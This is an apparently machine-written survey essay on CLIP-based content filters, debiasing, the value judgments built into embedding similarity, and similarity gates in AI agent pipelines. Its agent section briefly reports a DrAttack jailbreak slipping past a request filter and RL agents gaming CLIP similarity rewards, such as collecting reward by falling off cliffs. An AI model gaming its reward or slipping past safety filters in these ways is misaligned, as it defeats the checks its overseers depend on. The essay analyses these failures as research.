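Debiasing methods also change embeddings, but they target the link between a word and a group of people. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes DebiasLens, which adds a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to CLIP without changing CLIP's own weights. The autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a list eight times as long, mostly zeros. Each remaining entry, or "neuron", is then more likely to stand for one recognisable feature.

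DebiasLens trains this network on faces or captions without demographic labels. It then uses labels to find neurons that are active for nearly everyone in one group but not for the other groups. It sets the strongest of these neurons to zero, turns the activations back into an embedding, and mixes the result with the original in a ratio of 60 to 40.

They tested it by searching FairFace with phrases about occupations, activities and character, and measured how far the top 1,000 faces departed from an even split. The measure, Max Skew, takes the ratio of the most over-represented group's share to its share under an even split, and is the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied here by 100. For gender and occupations, changing CLIP's text encoder lowered Max Skew from 33.5 to 16.2, roughly a change from 70% of the faces being of one gender to 59%. An earlier method, Bend-VLM, reached 10.2 on the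 same phrases.

Correcting one attribute leaves others largely unchanged. Switching off race neurons in the image encoder lowered racial skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6 for random neurons. Switching off gender neurons left it at 56.8, and switching off age neurons raised it to 63.0. Even for gender skew, switching off gender neurons did little better than switching off random ones (10.5 against 10.6), so the rewriting itself may account for much of the improvement in gender skew.

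Debiasing doesn't determine which images a word should match. After a perfect correction, a search of portraits for "criminal" would return equal numbers of men and women, even though nothing in the portraits shows that they committed a crime. The correction also wouldn't change how the model distinguishes a boxing match from an assault.

The main results for the four safety-retrained models don't compare errors by the race or gender of the people shown. "Terrorist" is one of the concepts in ViSUv2, so ShieldCLIP's training probably moved that word's embedding, but it is unknown whether it is still closer to Middle Eastern faces than to others.

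### Erasing a concept or labelling it

A moderator needs to know when a picture shows an assault. If Safe-CLIP's training worked perfectly, the picture would have the same embedding as the harmless picture it was paired with, and no classifier that uses the embedding could tell them apart. Comparing the picture with the word "violence" might not help, because the retrained text encoder may have moved that word's embedding too.

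Image descriptions show what information the retrained encoders lose. The ShieldCLIP paper connects several encoders to LLaVA, a model that describes images. For one picture, LLaVA with the original CLIP described a sink full of red liquid that looked like blood and suggested that someone was injured. With Safe-CLIP it described a sink of dirty water, and with ShieldCLIP a sink of water with a spoon floating in it. With either retrained encoder, it described a pornographic picture as a woman enjoying some food.

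These descriptions are false and would mislead a blind user who relied on them, although the paper presents them as improvements and they may be improvements for a children's app. The scoring encourages this kind of error because it counts harmful descriptions without checking whether they are true. One of the judges, GPT-3.5, is prompted to flag any sentence that even minimally mentions a listed concept, such as "blood".

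A researcher who used such an encoder to count violent images in a dataset would probably find too few. An archivist collecting evidence of war crimes could have an even worse problem, because a search for violent images could return harmless ones. ShieldCLIP showed Llama 3.1 how to write unsafe captions with an example that changes "a man hugging a child" to "a man killing a child". Training on a pair like this teaches the encoder to make the reverse change, so a search for a man killing a child would tend to return images of a man hugging a child.

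HySAC suits these users better because it keeps unsafe pictures findable and can flag them. A moderator can look at a flagged picture and overrule the software, whereas users can't tell from a redirected search that anything is missing. But HySAC's flag, like Q16's score, does not distinguish between the categories. A service would also have to decide who may steer searches towards unsafe material.

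A service could use the original CLIP to detect and label pictures, and a retrained version to guide an image generator. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi and colleagues argue that retraining is safer than a separate filter because a user can't disable it just by editing the program. However, OpenAI's original weights are public, so someone who runs the generator on their own computer can put the original encoder back.

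## In what sense a distance can be a value judgment

The developers of Safe-CLIP and its successors decided which content to move and where to move it. Nobody made such a decision about the original CLIP, so it is less obvious that a filter built on CLIP makes a value judgment at all. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. "Violent", "obscene" and "hateful" are concepts that evaluate as well as describe, or whose proper use is in dispute.
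2. Anyone who applies such a concept to a case on which competent people differ takes a stand on that case.
3. A similarity filter applies these concepts to pictures, including some on which competent people differ.
4. Therefore, using the filter takes a stand on those pictures.

The conclusion is about using the filter. It does not establish how much of the judgment comes from the encoder and how much from the people who set the filter up.

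### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts that both evaluate and describe, such as "cruel" or "selfish". Thin concepts, such as "bad", do little more than evaluate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought that the use of thick terms is both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". The facts help determine whether an act is selfish, and if it is, that is often a reason not to do it.

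"Hateful" and "obscene" fit this account well. "Violent" is less clear, because a boxing fan can call a match violent without objecting to it. But if a service contrasts "violent" with "harmless" and hides any image closer to "violent", it is using the word as a reason to hide the image. "NSFW", one of the safety checker's forbidden concepts, is advice about where to open a picture and hardly describes the picture at all.

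Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" can still recognise an overt sexual display, but they tend to avoid calling it lewd. This suggests that the word combines a description with a separate verdict that the thing described is bad. If so, an engineer could build software that detects only what the word describes and let each service add its own verdict. An engineer who uses "lewd" or "obscene" as a label gives up that option, because the word's place in the embedding space depends on how people with particular moral views have used it.

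John McDowell influentially argued that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a concept like lewdness can't be separated. He thought an outsider couldn't predict which new cases insiders would call lewd without understanding what they object to. If the parts could be separated, the outsider could make these predictions by learning the descriptive part alone. A stronger claim, called shapelessness, is that no non-evaluative similarity unites the things an evaluative word covers. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible has to accept this claim.

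A similarity filter seems suited to testing shapelessness, since it sorts pictures by resemblance and has no moral outlook, but its results are hard to interpret. Q16's close match with its raters' verdicts does not clearly refute the claim, because the test left out pictures with middling ratings and Q16 also flagged spiders. CLIP also learned from captions written by people with moral outlooks, so closeness in its space may partly follow their evaluations. Failures would be equally hard to interpret, because Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors unrelated to evaluation can explain why evaluative words resist description.

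Step 2 of the argument holds whichever side is right. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, who defend separation, suggest that some thick words only partly specify the properties they describe. On their account, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good because of certain properties, without saying which. If "obscene" works in a similar way, two people can agree on what it means and still disagree about which sexual pictures it covers. A filter has to show or hide each picture, so it cannot leave those properties unspecified.

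### Disputes that more evidence doesn't end

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a bowling championship with no points and no judges. Each team has its own style, and its supporters call it the champion because they think it plays best. Some supporters care most about speed, others about direction or swerve. They all accept the same earlier team as the model of how to play, but they weigh its qualities differently. They are really arguing about the same thing, and no general principle will settle it.

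Gallie's examples include democracy, social justice and art. One of his conditions is that the concept must stand for a valued achievement, so "violent" fits only if we extend his account to terms of disapproval, as later writers have done. Disputes about obscenity fit his original account more closely, because they often depend on whether a picture is a work of art. Qu and colleagues disagree with Riccio and colleagues about whether a filter should block painted nudes, and neither team could persuade the other by measuring the paintings more accurately.

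The same pattern of weights can occur with "violent". Suppose people judge violence by how much physical force a picture shows and how little the victim consented. On scales from 0 to 1, a boxing match might score 0.9 for force and 0.1 for lack of consent, while a prisoner left in chains might score 0.2 and 0.9.

| Weights | Boxing match | Chained prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Force 70%, lack of consent 30% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
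| Force 30%, lack of consent 70% | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The numbers are invented, but any single score must rank one picture above the other or tie them. If the boxing match has the higher cosine with "violent", no threshold on that cosine can hide the prisoner and show the boxers. An operator who can adjust only the threshold has therefore accepted a ranking, and something like a choice of weights, that nobody wrote down.

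Some disagreements arise because people use one word for two different things. Gallie distinguished concepts confused in this way from contested ones. If one rater takes "violent" to mean "contains fighting" and another takes it to mean "unsuitable for children", splitting the label in two will end the argument. This is worth trying before concluding that a dispute is about values.

### Whose judgment it is

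One objection to step 3 is that software has no attitudes and so can't judge anything. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a version of this objection to Delphi, a language model trained on examples of people's moral judgments. The paper argues that ethics requires debate, and that debate requires agency, which such models lack.

CLIP seems neither to approve of pictures nor to object to them. A speed camera has no attitude to speeding either, yet the fines it triggers enforce somebody's judgment about how fast is too fast. The two cases differ because an authority chose the speed limit, while nobody chose where "violent" ends in CLIP's space.

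On one view, the embedding space already contains the judgment, because its distances reflect the evaluations of the people who wrote the captions. The gender counts by Girrbach and colleagues are good evidence that the way captions use words for social roles carries over into the distances, and there is no obvious reason why words of praise and blame should behave differently.

The people who wrote the captions didn't agree with one another. A boast about a beating and a protest against it may both contain the word "beating", and training uses them in the same way. The resulting distances reflect how often people posted each kind of caption and may not match any one writer's opinion.

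Another view is that the space only records how people use words, and that the judgment belongs to whoever picks the labels and thresholds. Hamidieh and colleagues searched for faces near "terrorist" to expose an association and accused nobody, but a company that used the same distances to refuse people entry would be accusing them. This view has the advantage of placing responsibility on people who can answer for their choices.

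Engineers have limited control over these judgments. An engineer who types "violent" can't know how the encoder will rank boxers and prisoners without testing it. The embedding space is also more than a record of the collected data, because developers have often removed image–text pairs they considered low in quality, and doing so involves a judgment about what the data should be good for.

### Changing the policy, then the encoder

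Changing only the policy would make no difference if the judgment were entirely in the space, and changing only the encoder would make no difference if it were entirely in the policy.

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that keeps its encoder fixed when the policy changes. The system turns each post, including any pictures and video, into a structured text summary and embeds the summary. It then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 past decisions. Each case has its own threshold, and it counts as a vote for its label if its cosine similarity to the new post reaches that threshold. The system gives the post the label with the most votes.

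Suppose a post has cosine similarities of 0.86 and 0.83 with two old cases, each with a threshold of 0.80, and no other case is close enough to affect its label. Both cases are labeled "low-risk", so the post is too. The company then tightens its policy and relabels both cases "mid-risk". The post is now "mid-risk" as well, although its embedding and cosine similarities haven't changed.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. Changing only the case library updated the system's classifications, and across the two policies its precision reached 86.8% and its recall 90.1% in the best categories. The system used text embeddings, but OpenAI found the same kind of effect with images when it tested CLIP on faces. Adding the label "child" removed most of the offensive labels from young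 children.

Before it embeds a post, the system of Lu and colleagues picks out suspicious passages, typically six to eight, and adds a summary of the main claim. This step stays the same when old cases are relabelled. If a new policy concerned something the step usually leaves out, relabelling would not restore it.

Changing the encoder has at least as large an effect. In the portrait tests by Birhane and colleagues, some CLIP models labelled few of the Black men "criminal" and others labelled nearly all of them, even though the models used the same labels and training data. The judgment therefore depends on both the encoder and the policy.

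This doesn't yet show that the encoder's contribution reflects values. A doctor who calls a patient overweight relies on a weighing scale and a cut-off. A faulty scale would also change the verdict, but that wouldn't mean the scale had values. It is faulty because its reading differs from what the patient weighs, which is a matter of fact. The portrait labels can be faulted on similar grounds, because nothing in a picture of a man in a grey T-shirt shows that he is a criminal. Every such label is unfounded, whichever encoder produced it.

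However, if one encoder places the photograph of the wrestlers nearer to "violent" and another places it nearer to "harmless", nobody can say which one is faulty without first deciding what "violent" should cover. In such cases, a company that chooses an encoder also makes a value judgment, even if it compared only prices.

Some line has to be drawn, and showing everything is a policy too. But a defender of filters who gives this reply accepts the argument's conclusion that somebody has to make a value judgment. The reply works better against critics who think a filter is illegitimate simply because it involves a judgment. They would need to show what is wrong with a particular line or with how a service drew it. Software also doesn't have to draw every line. The system of Lu and colleagues sends a post to a person if no past case is similar enough to count toward the decision.

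### The score as a measurement

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a way to separate faults from differences in values. They borrow it from the social sciences, where researchers often study things they can't observe directly, called constructs, such as social class or teacher quality. To measure a construct, researchers have to choose something observable and assume the two are connected.

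One of their examples is software that some American hospitals used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra support. The software predicted each patient's future costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. But Black patients had less access to care than white patients with similar needs, so less had been spent on them. An analysis of one such model found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Even if the software had predicted costs perfectly, it would still have measured need incorrectly.

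In a similarity filter, closeness to the word "violent" stands in for violence as cost stood in for need. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence. Four of these are especially relevant to filters:

| Kind of validity | Question about a "violent" score | Likely difficulty |
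|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it capture everything in the chosen definition, and nothing else? | Consent and purpose may be invisible in the picture |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures that people have already validated? | Two filters may agree because both use CLIP |
| Discriminant | Does it ignore things unrelated to violence? | Faces, clothes or lighting may change the score |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts, such as how upset viewers are? | Someone has to measure how upset they are |

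Work on language models shows why discriminant validity needs a separate test. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that models tend to rate sentences as more moral when they are more grammatical. The correlation was 0.40 even when the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were chosen to be equally predictable to the model. CLIP may mix up different kinds of "good" in a similar way, which would help explain why it mistook elegantly posed pornography for art.

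Jacobs and Wallach ask people who measure a contested construct to state which definition they are using. They think it is impractical to insist, as some researchers do, that everyone agree on a single definition first. A service could define "violent" as "shows one person injuring another who has not agreed to take part". Boxing would then not count, and people could test how often the score gets such cases wrong. Someone who thinks boxing should count could dispute the definition. Jacobs and Wallach want people to have such arguments about values openly, because hiding them in mathematics makes them less accessible to the people affected.

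Measurement still involves value judgments. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which treats intelligence as a thick concept, points out that values enter through how a measure is defined and which standards are chosen for calling it valid. Even so, this third view makes the best sense of the two comparisons. The policy supplies the definition and determines how the score is used, while the encoder supplies a measurement that may be good under one definition and poor under another. Without a definition, an operator cannot tell a fault in the encoder from a difference of opinion.

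### What a written policy adds

A written policy can contain distinctions that a cosine can't express. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) breaks moderation policies into rules about content, context and justification. A platform might prohibit swastikas, but treat museum accounts differently and allow any post that condemns Nazism. The last rule overrides the first because of the poster's purpose. An image's cosine with "hateful" can reflect the swastika and perhaps a display case around it, but it is a single number and can't represent the exception separately.

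*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) distinguishes between asking a model which of a community's rules a post breaks, if any, and asking it to predict, without a written policy, whether the post is harmful.

The difference matters most to someone whose picture has been removed. If the service cites a rule, the photographer can reply that the picture falls under the rule's exception for news, or that the exception is too narrow, and the service can reword the rule. If the service can say only that the picture scored 0.26 and the threshold was 0.25, the photographer can say little in reply, because they don't know what would have lowered the score or whether it should have been lower.

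Human moderators are biased too. According to *CoPE* (2025), companies generally write black-and-white policies for frontline moderators so that decisions depend as little as possible on any one person's judgment. Software has the advantage that auditors can measure a filter's bias precisely by running thousands of pictures through it, as Leu and colleagues did.

But bias in a widely used model may do more harm than the same bias in a person. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses language models that settle the meaning of disputed words such as "hate speech". It notes that a model applies its interpretation at great scale and that people often treat its output as final. Institutions, by contrast, usually have identifiable decision-makers and procedures for appeal. These concerns could also apply to an image filter. The paper also describes "normative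 smuggling", in which a model replaces the user's criteria with its own and presents the result as neutral. A "violent" score of 0.88 could easily mislead in this way because it looks like a measurement of the picture.

Writing rules down does not settle how to apply them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models that can read both text and images the same 177-rule policy from the social network Bluesky and asked them to judge 4,000 posts. Adding the detailed rules to short descriptions of the labels roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought their judgments closer to people's.

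The models still applied the policy differently. People judged 27 of 1,000 random posts unsafe. The published precision and recall imply that, with the full policy, Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 of the 1,000 and GPT-5.6 about 50. Majumdar and colleagues also asked two other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to cite the rules behind their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The two models cited similar rules when they agreed and much less similar ones when they disagreed. When they disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions.

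Each of the two models left about half of the rules uncited. Some of those rules may not have been relevant to the posts, and a model may cite a rule afterwards that didn't produce its verdict. Even so, people can read the citations, see that the models disagree about what an exception covers, and rewrite the exception. They can't do this when two encoders disagree about a picture, because there is no such text to revise.

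More detailed rules reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a panel of models applied written principles for the behaviour of AI systems. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what counted as humanity's benefit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see this as more than a failure of consistency, since reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity. They would be more worried if all the models had agreed, because agreement could make one contestable reading look like the only correct one.

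A system can combine similarity with written reasons. The case library of Lu and colleagues stores the reason for each past decision, so a moderator can read why a similar post got its label, but the reasons don't affect the vote. A stored reason also doesn't explain why the new post should count as the same kind of case, which may be what the post's author disputes.

### Whether disagreement means nobody is right

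A service with users in many countries has to decide whose understanding of "hateful" to write into its policy. Scenes that are harmful only in one region, like those in CuRSE-Bench, can still have a correct verdict in each region. If a gesture is an insult in one country and a greeting in another, a moderator who removes it in the first and allows it in the second can be right both times. A moderator who allows it in both because they don't know about the insult has made a factual mistake.

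In harder cases, people know the facts, such as what a cartoon of a religious figure means to believers, and still disagree about whether it is hateful or legitimate satire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes relativism as the view that moral truth or justification is relative to a culture or society. On this view, both verdicts could be correct, each by its own society's standards. Moral realists think that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or does, so on their view at least one verdict is mistaken if the two really conflict.

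Disagreement alone doesn't decide between these views. Philosophers have used it to argue both for and against realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains. The argument for realism is that two people who contradict each other seem to assume that there is something to be right about. Tersman (2026), in *Notes to Moral Disagreement*, mentions that relativists could reply that two speakers aren't genuinely disagreeing if the same moral sentence has different truth conditions for each of them. For moderation, this would have the odd consequence that the believer and the satirist aren't genuinely disagreeing when they argue about the cartoon.

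Neither moral relativism nor moral realism supports using distances in an embedding space to decide what is violent, sexual or hateful. A relativist could object that an encoder trained mostly on English captions applies some societies' standards to everyone. A realist could object that people may be wrong to label a kind of picture "hateful", however many of them do it.

On Gallie's account, people can argue about such cases without first settling what moral truth is. He thought that a good argument can have force even for people it doesn't convert, and can give someone who is wavering a sound reason to change sides. A believer's explanation of why a cartoon is degrading could therefore justify changing a policy, even if the satirist never accepts it. The people who write the policy would have to be able to hear the explanation and say which rule they changed because of it.

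## Similarity gates inside agent systems

In an agent system, a model plans and acts over many steps with tools, memory and other components. Any of these steps may contain a similarity gate, which passes, blocks or routes an item according to an embedding similarity. Most intermediate results go straight to another program without a person seeing them, so a photographer is less likely to notice a filter's decision and object to it than if the filter were used outside an agent system.

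### Where agents use similarity

| Use | What the software compares | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A request or picture with harmful examples or concepts | The item passes or stops |
| Search | A query with stored documents, memories or pictures | The agent receives only the closest few |
| Choosing tools | A request with descriptions of tools | The agent can use only the tools at the top of the list |
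| Caching | A new question with old ones | The agent may reuse an old answer |
| Removing duplicates | Two documents | The software may delete one |
| Reward | A picture of the current situation with a description of the goal | A learning program repeats whatever scored highly |

Suppose a newspaper's agent picks pictures for an article about school wrestling. It could leave out a photograph of two wrestlers because the photograph's embedding is too close to that of the word "violent", or because ten other items rank above it in a search. The editor sees only the pictures that remain.

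*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes a short program for searching images with CLIP. It returns the two stored pictures closest to the query, with no similarity threshold, so a search for "violence" among its three example pictures (a cat, a dog and a city) would still return two of them. *MuSEAgent* (2026) describes an agent that can call CLIP as a tool to compare a picture with several texts.

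Agents also use text embeddings to choose their tools. In a test with 121 tools, *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the closest description belonged to the right tool 92.1% of the time. The search took less than 91 milliseconds and cut the text about tools that the model had to read by over 99%. But similar tools are harder to tell apart. On a test made up of such cases, *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026) reports 66.4% accuracy for plain embedding similarity. An agent that confused its tools for archiving and deleting files that often could do a lot of damage.

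### Blocking and ranking

When a gate blocks an item, the software can record the decision and tell the person who submitted it. A ranking can hide an item without blocking it. If the agent reads only the first ten results and the relevant photograph is ranked fortieth, the log shows an ordinary, successful search.

According to *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025), the gap between images and texts in CLIP's space can cause irrelevant texts to outrank a relevant picture, because a written query tends to lie closer to any text than to any image. When 99% of the documents in a collection were screenshots, the few remaining texts dominated the results regardless of the query.

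*Chaos in the Text* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on six collections of charts, slides and other visual documents. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. One version of CLIP averaged 48.1 on the original collections. When the researchers merged the collections and stored some documents as text, some as images and some as both, its average fell to 9.2. SigLIP 2's average fell from 40.9 to 3.8.

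Merging the collections also made each search harder, because more documents competed for the same ten places. But adjusting CLIP's embeddings to correct for the gap between images and texts raised its score on the mixed collection from 9.2 to 36.0, so the gap probably caused most of the drop. Sun and colleagues also propose a training method that treats the text, image and combined versions of a document as equally correct answers.

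Suppose an agent searches an archive for evidence of police violence. Its ten search results could all be loosely related paragraphs, and it would never open the photograph of the beating. People would notice the omission only if they already knew the photograph was in the archive.

### Why engineers use fast gates

The main appeal of these gates is speed. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks requests before they reach a language model. A small text encoder turns each request into 384 numbers, and a classifier trained on 26,000 labelled requests estimates the probability that it is harmful. The filter blocks requests with a probability of at least 0.25. It runs on the operator's own computers, so private requests don't have to go to an outside moderation service.

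Embedding and classifying a request took 37.6 milliseconds with the fastest classifier. Ahmed and colleagues compare this with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies requests, and 723 milliseconds for SafeDecoding, which changes how a model writes its answers. They took those two figures from earlier papers and did not rerun the systems on their own hardware. The 37.6 milliseconds also excludes some overheads, and the whole process averaged 55 milliseconds with that classifier. One request in a hundred took more than 285 milliseconds.

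Even so, the difference matters to an agent that makes many checks in a row. Fifty checks would take about 3 seconds at 55 milliseconds each and about 13 seconds at 255 milliseconds each.

The most accurate classifier caught 95.9% of the harmful requests, but at the usual threshold it missed all 60 examples of DrAttack, a method that hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking one. It caught all 60 when the threshold was lowered to 0.03. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, wrongly blocked 5.4% of the harmless requests.

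Ahmed and colleagues report that the lower threshold caused no false alarms, but their figures conflict. They write that no harmless test request scored above 0.027, but the precision they report for the same classifier implies that roughly one in twenty scored above 0.25. It is therefore unclear how many false alarms the lower threshold causes.

### An audit of cosine thresholds

Reflex-Guard learns a boundary from labelled examples, but many other gates compare two texts and apply a fixed threshold to their cosine similarity. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits gates of this kind, including two from LlamaIndex and LangChain, toolkits for building software around language models. All the audited gates use text embeddings.

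| Component | Question it is supposed to answer | Cosine cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in a working system | Does a rewritten instruction still mean the same? | 0.60 |
| LlamaIndex's answer evaluator | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 |
| Semantic cache | Can the agent reuse an earlier answer? | 0.80 |
| LangChain's redundancy filter | Does this document repeat another? | 0.95 |

People can reverse an instruction by changing one word, while a faithful restatement may change nearly all of them. Frias measured shared wording as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Natural reversals scored about 0.72 and full restatements about 0.06. A gate that responds mainly to wording will therefore approve the reversal and reject the restatement.

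The audit compared each original instruction with four variants to separate wording from meaning. The examples below, for the instruction "Withhold the study drug", are invented.

| | Shares most of the words | Shares few words |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the trial drug | Do not give them any of this medicine |
| Opposite decision | Administer the study drug | Let patients take their dose as planned |

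Frias tested nine encoder configurations on 80 pairs, built from ten originals for each of two tasks. Every configuration separated pairs with high word overlap from pairs with low overlap almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. When overlap was held constant, the AUROC for telling the same decision from the opposite one ranged from 0.44 to 0.82.

The results depend heavily on which sentences are compared. When natural reversals were compared only with full restatements, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task, because every reversal scored higher than every restatement. The two best configurations reached 0.79 to 0.90 when reversals were compared with paraphrases that had equally high overlap. Some encoders therefore represent the difference between "withhold" and "administer", but in ordinary text the effect of wording can outweigh it.

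A good encoder still doesn't make a fixed cut-off reliable. Frias tried five cut-offs found in real software with each configuration and task, making 90 combinations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on same-decision and opposite-decision pairs, is 0.5 for guessing. Its median across the combinations was 0.525, and it never exceeded 0.700.

The drift guard did worst, catching none of 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The guard raises an alarm only below 0.60, and all 56 edits scored at least 0.83. It also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it never raised an alarm.

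Even the best cut-off, chosen using the test answers, gave the guard a balanced accuracy below 0.58. The guard's scores were especially poor at detecting changed quantities and edits that weakened "must" to "should".

The toolkit components made related mistakes at their default settings. Depending on the encoder, the answer evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers. In 20% to 90% of cases, the redundancy filter deleted the document that conflicted with the original. An agent reading the remaining documents would have no sign that a conflicting one had existed.

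Frias also tried some obvious fixes. Switching to a better encoder failed. Adding word overlap to the calculation raised balanced accuracy to 0.75 on one set of texts, but it was only 0.53 on texts written in a separate session. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did no better on the second set.

The test sets are small, with only ten pairs for each combination of task, wording and decision. A language model generated the texts as short instructions in a narrow style, and one person labelled the pairs. The best configuration's AUROC of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00, so the ranking of the encoders is uncertain. The drift guard's failure is clearer, because its cut-off was so far from every score. But Frias audited only one working system from end to end, and the results don't show how often agents reverse instructions in normal use.

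### Tests with images

No comparable audit of image–text gates inside agents seems to exist. The closest is an experiment in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which compared correct and altered captions for 22,000 pictures. The alterations lowered the median CLIP cosine only from 0.303 to 0.294, so more than half of the altered captions would still pass LAION's cut-off of 0.28. This is partly because CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, or pieces of words, and in 43% of the pairs the change came after that point.

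Researchers have tested image–text similarity more directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated human-shaped robot this way. At each step, the reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture of the robot and a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", so nobody had to write a formula for kneeling.

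One of the researchers checked 100 attempts at each of eight poses and judged that the robot had learned five perfectly. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. With the three smaller of four CLIP models, the robot never managed to kneel. With the largest, more realistic colours and textures raised the success rate for kneeling from 36% to 91%, and then moving the camera raised it to 100%.

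These results depend on goals that a single picture can show. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that a short phrase may leave out part of what people want, and that this risk grows as tasks become more complex. A phrase such as "a robot restraining someone without violence" would have all the same problems as the word "violence", and the robot would learn whichever movements CLIP rated most similar to the phrase.

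In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested similarity rewards in three games that require many steps, using encoders trained on pictures or videos with text. The encoders gave high scores even when the researchers negated the instruction or put its steps in the wrong order. In one game, where the goal was to take a key and leave the room, the program collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

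Programs with the two similarity rewards scored 49% and 41% lower on average than a program rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations. A program with no extra reward scored only 28% lower than that program, so adding the similarity rewards made learning worse. In a separate experiment, rewarding the wrong situations did more damage than failing to reward some of the right ones.

Huang and colleagues then gave the reward only once and only above a strict threshold, and they reduced it for instructions that the encoder seemed to recognise too often. Average scores rose by 67% and 22% for the two systems, although both did worse in one of the games. *VLAW* (2026) describes a different approach to robot training, in which researchers show a vision-language model a short video and ask whether the task succeeded. The model's plain yes-or-no answers indicated success too often, so the researchers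 still had to choose a threshold, and they counted a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8.

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest test of social judgments in a system that acts. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, they gave a simulated robot blocks with photographs of faces on them and commands such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". Nothing in the photographs showed that anyone was a criminal, but the robot's CLIP-based controller still put blocks in the box, and its selections followed racial and gender stereotypes. It was also less likely to recognise women and people of colour.

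Hundt and colleagues argue that the robot should have stopped and refused. On their benchmark, a switched-off robot did better than the working one because it never carried out such a command. The experiment shows that an association between faces and words can lead to a physical action when no step checks whether the command makes sense. It tested a complete controller rather than a cosine threshold, so it can't show how much of the behaviour came from CLIP's distances.

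### Bias carried into retrieval

Search is a more common use of image–text encoders than robotics. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether associations in the embedding space carry over to search results. They used two sizes of CLIP and the newer BLIP-2, with faces and phrases for six groups defined by race and gender.

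One experiment measured how much closer each face was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. It then used each face to retrieve the 500 closest sentences from a collection of about 20,000, each containing one word that people had rated for pleasantness. The last step was to calculate a rank correlation between the first measure and the average pleasantness of the retrieved sentences. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the faces in the same order.

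| Search | Association measured | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces used to find words | With pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.81 |
| Group names used to find pictures | With pleasant and unpleasant pictures | 0.78 |
| Pictures of other subjects used to find group names | With groups | 0.91 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant words used to find faces | With groups | 0.78 |

Across 114 analyses, including some that checked simple retrieval of groups or pleasantness, the average correlation was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Associations with pleasantness were most negative for Black women and Black men and most positive for Asian women. The larger CLIP model usually had higher correlations than the smaller one.

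High correlations are partly a result of the method, because both measures use cosines from the same encoder. Ghate and colleagues reply that the correlation is not automatic, since its strength varied between groups. When BLIP-2 searched for pictures using group names, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men.

The correlations describe differences among faces or phrases within a group, so they don't measure how much worse one group's results are than another's. A correlation of 0.83 could occur with a large gap or a very small one. The study also used plain sentences and standardised portraits instead of a working agent. It gives good reason to expect ranking to pass on an encoder's associations, but operators would need to measure the effect in their own systems.

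### How small gaps accumulate

Suppose a gate passes 98% of one group's harmless pictures and 94% of another's. If a picture has to pass several such gates and their errors are independent, the pass rates multiply and the four-point gap widens.

| Number of gates | 98% per gate | 94% per gate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% | 4 points |
| 2 | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
| 5 | 90% | 73% | 17 points |
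| 10 | 82% | 54% | 28 points |

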